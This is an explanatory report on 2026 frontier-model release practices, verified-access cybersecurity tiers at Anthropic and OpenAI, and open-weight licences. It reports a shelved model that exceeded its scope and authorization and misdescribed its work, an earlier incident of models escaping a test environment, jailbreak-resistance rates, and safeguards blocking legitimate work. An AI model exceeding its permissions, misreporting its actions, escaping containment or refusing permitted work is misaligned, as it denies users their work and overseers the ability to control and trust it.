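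Astra had to meet a second condition before release, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI judged that they did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around the safeguards on cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

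OpenAI began rolling out GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its application-based cybersecurity programme. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to reach all its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers "over the coming days". Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that people on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get it. A week after launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed the model as available in its work and coding products and through the API. Large organisations could add a further stage, because access was off until their own administrators turned it on.

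OpenAI released Astra's more dangerous abilities more slowly. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model for advanced cybersecurity. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government, but the company declined to name the organisations in it. OpenAI would extend access through a scheme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse.

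On 5 November OpenAI announced a separate model for this work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while keeping to the scope that researchers set. Like the Fable and Mythos split, this places a restricted product for specialists beside a general one. However, Mythos 5 is the public model with some safeguards lifted, while GPT-6 Cyber was given its own training.

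### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work poorly is hard for any customer to supervise.

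This is the clearest case in the record of a developer refusing to take a planned step. But the developer found the problem through internal tests, without needing a limited release to customers to reveal it. The case therefore supports testing before release more than it supports staged release.

GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it launched at the same time in ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and the API. Yet its risk ratings were, if anything, more worrying than its predecessor's. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was again rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it was OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

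OpenAI relied on wider monitoring and stricter filters instead of a gradual release. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI said the tighter safeguards restricted some legitimate security testing. GPT-6 Astra had also been on sale for more than ten weeks, which would have given the company considerable experience with a similar model. That makes a same-day launch easier to defend, although Bloomberg's report includes no score showing how much the new model had improved on the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

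### Conditions without pass marks

Anthropic said a wider release depended on robust safeguards, Google on feedback and refinements, and OpenAI on the right calibration. None of the launch posts and reports described above specifies in advance a result that would have stopped the next step.

Developers publish measurements together with the decisions they are meant to justify. Readers can learn that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests, or that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable's classifiers. But they can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed Astra if it had refused only 85%, or what Anthropic would have done if AISI had completed its jailbreak.

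OpenAI comes closest to publishing a criterion, because it defines the Critical level and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. The definition establishes when a model needs protection but not how much is enough, and two careful people could disagree about what "sufficiently minimize" requires. In April, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing. It had published some of the partners' results by early June, but the release didn't have to wait for the report, and Fable 5 came out on day 63.

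A usable condition for release might be that three outside teams each attack the final version for 500 hours (the numbers are invented) and none of them finds a universal jailbreak. A company can name some results that would certainly make it stop a release and still keep the right to stop for other reasons. It may need that right even when a model passes every listed test, because the tests can't cover problems nobody has thought of.

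### What a small group can reveal

Even a developer with strict criteria would need a trial that can produce the relevant evidence. Whether a trial can do so depends heavily on how common the problem is, as the simple arithmetic below shows. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for any of these models.

Suppose 200 people use a model independently and none of them causes an incident. If each person has a chance p of causing one, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the trial is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by n when none of n people causes an incident. Among one million users, a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 people causing incidents.

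A release to 200 users is very unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If 1 account in 100,000 misuses the model in a particular way, a group of that size has about a 0.2% chance of including at least one such account. The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of including one, and should expect ten such accounts after a launch to a million people.

These calculations also assume that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only half, the upper limit after a clean trial of 200 doubles to about 3%. Each of the 200 organisations may also have many employees using the model. These extra users add evidence, but less than the same number of strangers would, because colleagues tend to share tasks and habits.

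A short preview can find frequent problems, such as classifiers that block routine work, tools that break and tasks that cost too much. A fault that appears in 1% of sessions has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 independent sessions, and one that appears in 5% is almost certain to. Google's 13 days make sense for finding faults this common.

The harder problem is that developers choose the first users because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so an absence of misuse among them is very little evidence of how the public will behave. A bank or the maintainer of an operating system has a reputation to lose and a contract with the developer, unlike a criminal who opens an account under a false name. Adding more trusted partners makes the trial larger but still doesn't test what such a criminal would do with the model.

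Early users may also have a different product from later users. Glasswing partners used Mythos for the same work that Fable's classifiers divert to a weaker model. Anthropic could learn from their experience what the model was capable of, and hence what the classifiers had to stop, but not how well the classifiers would hold up against hostile strangers.

Vetted users are better placed to reveal what a model does wrong by itself. An agent can exceed its permissions for an honest customer as easily as for a dishonest one, and the honest customer is more likely to report it. A limited stage might have exposed this fault in GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI hadn't found it first. But the faults users find depend on the tasks they give the model, so security specialists won't discover how an agent behaves when it handles somebody's accounts.

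To test for deliberate misuse, it is better for a developer to pay people to attempt it than to wait for a trusted user to try. Anthropic's bug bounty paid people in this way. But its 1,000 hours of testing is little compared with a public launch, when 1,000 people each spending an hour looking for a bypass would match it on the first day.

### Does a small advance need stages?

Sceptics argue that staging matters only when a model can do substantially more than anything already available. If the new model is only slightly better, people who want to misuse it could do nearly as much with an existing one, so opening it gradually prevents little. Even for a much more capable model, careful testing, robust safeguards and monitoring could make stages unnecessary. This argument implies that staging matters more when a developer does those things badly.

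The 2026 releases fit this pattern quite well. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as far ahead of its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, in cybersecurity, and the model had found thousands of unrepaired flaws. An early general release would have let anyone with an account find those flaws too. GPT-6.2 Astra was a smaller step. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts it 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

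Small changes from one model to the next can be a problem because they add up, as they did in the credibility scores of GPT-2's successive sizes. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a limited stage.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a minor update by its version number, because of its behavior rather than any gain in capability. A model can be barely more capable than its predecessor and still be worse at following instructions, so a rule based on capability alone would not have stopped Astra's release.

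## How do verified-access tiers work?

Safeguards strict enough for the public also hinder penetration testers, who are paid to break into computers with the owner's permission. By August 2026 many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In verified-access programmes, members prove who they are and what work they do, and the developer relaxes some of the safeguards on their accounts.

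OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by access tier. When a user asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a publicly known vulnerability, an ordinary account gets a warning, or a refusal with an offer of safer help. A verified account gets the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks to run the code against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even for a verified account, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, goes ahead.

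When a user asks a model to test a website, the request doesn't show whether the website's owner has agreed to the test. The developer therefore checks the person making the request, which only partly establishes whether the owner has agreed.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's scheme is the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). OpenAI's is part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. Applicants go through much the same steps in both.

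Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that an administrator applies to the CVP on behalf of an organisation, and that individuals with a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier. With OpenAI, any employee of an organisation can start its application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

Applicants then have to prove their identity and their purpose. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Identity documents don't show what somebody plans to do with an exploit, so applicants also describe their security work. For the higher tiers they need evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.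 This evidence is about past work, and a tester with an excellent record could still misuse the model.

Next, applicants accept contract terms. Both companies restrict the work to systems the user owns or has permission to test, and forbid members from passing their access on to customers without a separate arrangement. OpenAI's policy also covers users who have permission but exceed it.

After approval, someone usually has to turn on the relaxed safeguards. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator assigns them to a workspace, which is a separate area with its own members and can't be the default one. At OpenAI, an administrator enables them for particular people or projects, and for newer models the user also has to turn them on for each request. In the Codex app, the setting is off by default. At an approved bank, the marketing staff therefore keep the ordinary safeguards, as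 does a security engineer who forgets to turn on the relaxed ones. On Anthropic's individual and small-team plans, however, access turns on automatically, and on Team plans it applies to every user.

Monitoring continues for as long as the member has access. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default people review warnings from its automated systems.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove a member for serving customers without approval. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme's help page doesn't describe any appeal for removed members.

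### Anthropic's three tiers

The CVP began in April 2026 with one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. According to Cycode, a security company that joined, Anthropic would not lift its blocks on activities with little or no legitimate defensive use, such as writing ransomware, but could lift them for risky work that also had a clear defensive use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

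On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing, which provided access to Mythos, with its Cyber Verification Program and divided the combined program into three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members moved into the top tier, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they needed no new approval for models they already used.

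The table uses some security terms. Penetration testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and a red team does this while imitating a real adversary. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password, and phishing-resistant MFA uses proof that a fake login page can't capture. An API key is a secret code that lets software use an account.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
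|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, work on detecting attacks, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating adversaries, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
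| Approved users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity check and a description of the security work | Also proof of offensive security work, which varies by type of applicant | Authority to test critical systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security duties | MFA; new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant MFA, new API keys at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team duties, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
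| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |
| Forbidden | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

The security duties guard against criminals who take over a verified account to get its relaxed safeguards without passing any check. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen key works. Applicants attest that they have these controls, which is weaker evidence than an inspection, but Anthropic enforces some of the rules through its software. In the developer console, a Red Team workspace must have API keys turned off. If an organisation exceeds its user cap, which includes administrators, every workspace loses the relaxed safeguards until the number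 of users comes down.

Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, since their main job is to protect their systems. Specialized Access is for teams authorized to test such systems by attacking them, so running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for it.

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reports these results:

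- Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The 34 successes are 68% of the attempts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate for the model without safeguards, so Red Team Access removes practically all technical restraint on these tasks. Anthropic still blocks some activities in that tier in real time, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. For other attacks, it relies on vetting users, the contract, and detecting misuse.

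The Defense result is harder to judge. The tier isn't meant for multistage attacks, so blocking 46 out of 50 is mostly the intended result. But a block "at some point" may come after the model has already done useful work for an attacker. The figures also don't measure how often Defense Access blocks the malware analysis and incident response it is supposed to allow. Anthropic warns members that every tier will sometimes block permitted work.

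### Data retention and its exceptions

Security teams have good reason to dislike data retention, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws and attackers could steal the stored copies. But Anthropic has equally good reason to require it, because someone can split an attack into many innocent-looking requests, and investigators may need the earlier ones to recognise the later ones as part of an attack.

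Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models. They can use the CVP for internal work with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic doesn't keep their requests and answers. Anthropic also plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

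The rule also affects which cloud services members can use. Amazon Bedrock, which offers Claude alongside other companies' models, doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the CVP there.

Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately with the company. Keeping data for monitoring is also different from training on it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that customers can continue to opt out of having their Daybreak use included in training.

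### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a six-person penetration-testing firm with an Anthropic Team plan wants Red Team Access. According to Anthropic's help page, Team plans are eligible only for Defense Access, so the firm would first need an Enterprise or API account.

An established testing firm can qualify with a single proof in its own name. This could be a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The small firm has none of these, so it has to provide all of the following:

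- proof that the business has been registered for a year or more
- a public description of the testing it offers
- two or more testers who hold certificates in offensive security
- a document from the past year that shows real client work, such as a test report or a client's reference, with confidential details removed

The firm also attests to the security duties in the table. A six-person company may never have run background checks on its staff, and would have to do so before it could truthfully attest to them. Meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee approval. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

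Once approved, the firm may use Claude to attack its own network but not a client's, so the approval covers little of the work it is paid for. By default, every tier covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug bounty research that the firm does independently.

To work for clients, the firm has to register a "managed service", in which its own staff operate Claude. In the application, the firm describes how the service runs and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. This review has a target of about one week. The firm can apply only after it has been accepted into the programme, so if it waits for Red Team approval first, the two targets add up to three weeks.

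With both approvals, the firm can test clients' systems with their permission. It still may not:

- let a client prompt the model or see its raw output
- give a client results that its staff haven't reviewed
- run a denial-of-service test, even if the client asks for one
- test a power grid's high-risk safety systems, which would require Specialized Access
- sell a self-service penetration-testing product built on its Red Team Access

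The last restriction exists because Anthropic accepts customer-facing products only under Defense Access, with data retention on, and only if customers can't direct the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. The argument is stronger for patches than for penetration-test reports, which may contain a working exploit that the client could misuse.

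### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme is older than Anthropic's. Machine Herald (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. At the end of April, OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber began as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version on 22 June.

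On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers under their current names, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Red is for organisations, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. The Daybreak help page sets no user caps or review targets like Anthropic's.

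OpenAI tightened its security requirements as it widened access. From 1 June, individual members using its most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection. From 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login.

### What Blue and Red change

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's cyber filters but does not change the model's trained refusals. Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

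OpenAI compared how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model still refused. The test leaves out the ordinary defensive work that Blue is for, so Blue may still be useful to most of its members.

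A model that refuses less isn't necessarily better at the work. In another OpenAI test, where models had to find and report vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol with Blue also performed best on a difficult exploit-development test when each model had 300 turns.

The help page lists which models have reduced refusals in each tier:

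| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
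| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A member with only Blue approval therefore gets nothing extra from GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model's safeguards block a task, the member has to go back to a model such as GPT-6 Sol or apply for Red. Blue becomes less valuable each time OpenAI releases a new general model and limits its reduced refusals to Red.

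Neither tier covers members' own customers. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or build it into a product. It directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme, where they can build OpenAI's cyber models into their security services.

### The extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and gave it first to selected Red customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. For now, an organisation needs to pass one review for Red and another for the model.

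The organisation also has to complete a security setup, which OpenAI checks. API requests have to come from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key won't work from a criminal's own computer. Customers with zero data retention also have to set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA. The tier now controls access to additional ability as well as to a model that refuses fewer requests. This change from GPT-5.5-Cyber helps explain the extra caution. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including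 588 that were previously unknown.

Checking the customer doesn't stop an AI agent from exceeding its permissions. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase both this risk and the risk of deliberate misuse. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which a separate check reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of an earlier incident in which its models escaped a test environment, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work.

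### A Critical model on general sale

OpenAI makes some of its most dangerous models available without verification. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra, which is rated Critical, as the company's most capable model in broad deployment. OpenAI then put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale with the same rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol also reached the Critical level. Both GPT-6.2 models are available through the API and to ChatGPT customers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans.

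Plus subscribers and Red customers can use the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but Red approval changes its safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, is available only to approved users.

The public safeguards are very important under this arrangement because a subscriber who finds a reliable way round them gets much of what OpenAI offers Red customers, without any identity check. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In early tests, the 6.2 models resisted attempts to get round the safeguards less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted the limits on what they refuse before release.

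OpenAI acknowledges that stricter defaults make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. Before GPT-6 Astra's launch, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explained that a mistaken block may require ChatGPT or Codex users to review the flagged action, but stops the task if it is run through the API.

### Separate approval for biology

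The CVP adjusts only Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so members of every tier still meet the usual blocks on biology. Anthropic planned the reverse for the biology researchers' version of Mythos 5, with biology safeguards relaxed and cyber safeguards kept. By November it offered Mythos 5.2 to organisations verified in the life sciences.

Verifying users separately for cybersecurity and biology makes sense, because evidence that someone qualifies for one is little evidence that they qualify for the other. A penetration-testing certificate doesn't show that its holder works in a properly run laboratory. OpenAI likewise keeps its other safeguards in place after Daybreak approval, and it rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability.

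### How many bad applicants get through?

Even an accurate check can turn away many more honest people than malicious ones. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a verification check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 9,950 |
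| Admitted | 5 | about 9,452 |
| Rejected | 45 | about 498 |

The check cuts the share of malicious people from 1 in 200 applicants to about 1 in 1,900 members, but about 92% of the people it rejects are honest. A stricter check might catch 98% of malicious applicants but reject 15% of honest ones. It would admit only one malicious person and turn away about 1,490 honest ones. Whether this is better depends on how much damage a malicious member could do, so a stricter check is more reasonable for Red Team Access than for Defense Access.

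Suppose everyone rejected by the first check applies again, and the second check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. About 473 of the 498 honest people who were rejected now get in, but so do four or five more malicious people, nearly doubling the number of malicious people admitted. In practice, the two checks shouldn't be independent, because a company can keep a record of the first application and ask for better evidence.

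The 45 malicious applicants who are rejected can still use the public model with its standard safeguards. The programme's added risk comes from the five who are approved and now face fewer safeguards, and a developer should weigh that risk against the benefit to more than 9,400 defenders. There may be more than five malicious users, since an approved organisation can have many users. Anthropic limits this risk in its two higher tiers by letting organisations add only people from the team named in the application.

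### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the entry requirements, security duties and forbidden uses, and they can test how the public versions respond to security requests. They can't do the screening calculation for either real programme, because the companies' programme pages and launch posts don't give the necessary numbers, including how many people applied, how many the company approved in each tier, how much misuse it found and how many accounts it removed.

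Little information is available about membership. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. AppSec Santa, a security site, describes one researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. This case shows that approval could be quick under the earlier, single-level programme, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic approved people or whether it chose well.

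Evidence of benefits is easier to find. Google fixed a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the flaw has a public CVE number. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That total is harder to check because it comes from a survey of some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

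A published count of removed accounts would be hard to interpret by itself, because a company that reported none might have excellent vetting or might be failing to notice misuse. With the company's agreement, an independent tester could apply with false documents and then attempt forbidden work from any approved account. The tester could estimate how well the vetting works from the share of false applications the company rejects, and how well the monitoring works from the share of forbidden attempts it notices.

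## Can a licence govern weights that anyone can download?

A developer that publishes weights can't close a rule-breaker's account as a host can, so it has to rely on the licence. It is doubtful that a court would enforce such a licence against misuse, at least in the United States, and the licences of most popular open-weight models don't forbid misuse.

### Four kinds of licence

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of several licences for AI models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) examines whether American courts would enforce terms like these. The table gives one example of each main kind of licence.

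| Kind | Example | What one clause provides | What it asks of a downstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, written for software | A "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" | Keep the licence and notices with any copy; no limits on use |
| Community | Meta's licence for Llama 2 | No use of the model or its output "to improve any other large language model" | Check the company's own conditions before building a product |
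| Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) | BigScience's licence | No use to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | Obey a list of forbidden uses and pass it on with the model |
| Non-commercial or research-only | Cohere's terms for its model Aya Expanse | No "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes" | Keep the model and its output out of commercial work |

Community licences vary the most, because each company writes its own. Meta's is the best known. The Llama 2 licence of 2023 allowed most companies to use the model commercially, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model derived from Llama. With Llama 3.2, it withheld the versions that can read images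 from people and companies in the European Union.

Some developers combine research-only terms with a request form, as Meta did with the first LLaMA before the weights leaked. The form gives the developer a record of who agreed to the terms, which a public download link doesn't provide.

### What the popular models use

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or the similar MIT licence. Only 106 (21.2%) had a licence or model card (the page describing the model) that referred to a usage policy. Another 75 had no explicit licence.

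Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 96 of the 500, but the policy has almost no effect. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Nearly all the licences are Apache 2.0, which gives broad rights to everyone and lists all the conditions for passing copies on. Chae and colleagues conclude that a separate document therefore cannot legally forbid particular uses. A developer who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 can reasonably assume that the licence allows any use, though other laws still apply.

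The Chinese developer DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V2 and V3 models. Its distilled models come under the MIT licence, but the terms of the model each one was based on also apply, so anyone using a version based on Llama must also comply with Meta's licence. Selling Mistral Large 4 as a service requires a separate agreement, but this is a commercial condition, not a limit on misuse.

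Use restrictions are rarer across Hugging Face as a whole than among its popular models. In September 2022, 0.54% of its model repositories used an OpenRAIL licence, a type of RAIL that allows open use except for a list of forbidden purposes, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By May 2025, McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% of models had licences that forbid certain uses, while 61.5% had open-source licences. Only about 650,000 of the 1.7 million models they examined had any licence, so the percentages must refer to those. Roughly 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, less than 5% of the total.

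McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where people could assemble their own RAIL from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. In 14 months, users created 308 licences, most often for research only. They seldom chose the clauses about activities that could kill or injure people, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

### The dispute over "open source"

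The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says people must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. Foster (2025) notes in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that many AI companies meet only some of these conditions. Critics call this "open washing" because it makes the companies look more ethical and public-spirited than their terms justify.

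OSI's definition for software also forbids licences from discriminating against any field of activity. A licence that bans harassment or medical advice therefore can't be open source, even if nearly everyone agrees with the ban. Llama's licence fails for this reason. A Qwen model under Apache 2.0 passes this test but may still fail OSI's separate definition for AI, which requires developers to share the code used to train and evaluate the model, and the training data where possible.

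PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefers highly open models with a licence that forbids unethical uses. Under the Open Source Initiative's rules, a model with such a licence can't be called "open source". *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* finds no settled view on how open-source principles should apply to weights, and says that leading developers still write their own licences.

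The "open-source" label also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, as the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains. The term "open-weight" avoids the dispute over the label, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes it from "open-source".

### Does anyone own the weights?

Open-source licences get their legal force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is normally infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. If someone breaks a condition, the permission no longer covers them and the owner can sue. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008.

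Henderson and Lemley argue that a licence probably can't rely on American copyright to control model weights, because copyright protects only what a human author has created. Researchers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

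A developer could argue that weights deserve protection even though people can't read them, because courts protect compiled software, which people can't read either. But a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights in human language.

Henderson and Lemley reject two other routes to copyright:

- The developer could claim the training data as a creative collection. But most developers don't own that data, and taking nearly everything available online involves little creative choice. A developer that argued its model contained copies of protected works would also be helping the authors who are suing AI companies.
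- The developer could rely on the software that runs the model, which copyright probably does protect. But users can easily run the weights with other software.

If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, copyright law doesn't require users to have the developer's permission, so the developer can't enforce a licence by withdrawing it. A model under a restrictive licence would then be nearly as free to use as one under Apache 2.0.

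### Contracts and strangers

A developer without copyright in the weights can still try to enforce the licence as a contract. This is more likely to work against people who clicked "agree" before downloading, as Meta and Stability AI require on their official pages. But a contract binds only the people who made it. People often upload copies of models to other pages with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never have agreed to any terms.

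Even a valid contract may conflict with federal copyright law, which overrides state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright. American courts disagree about how far this goes:

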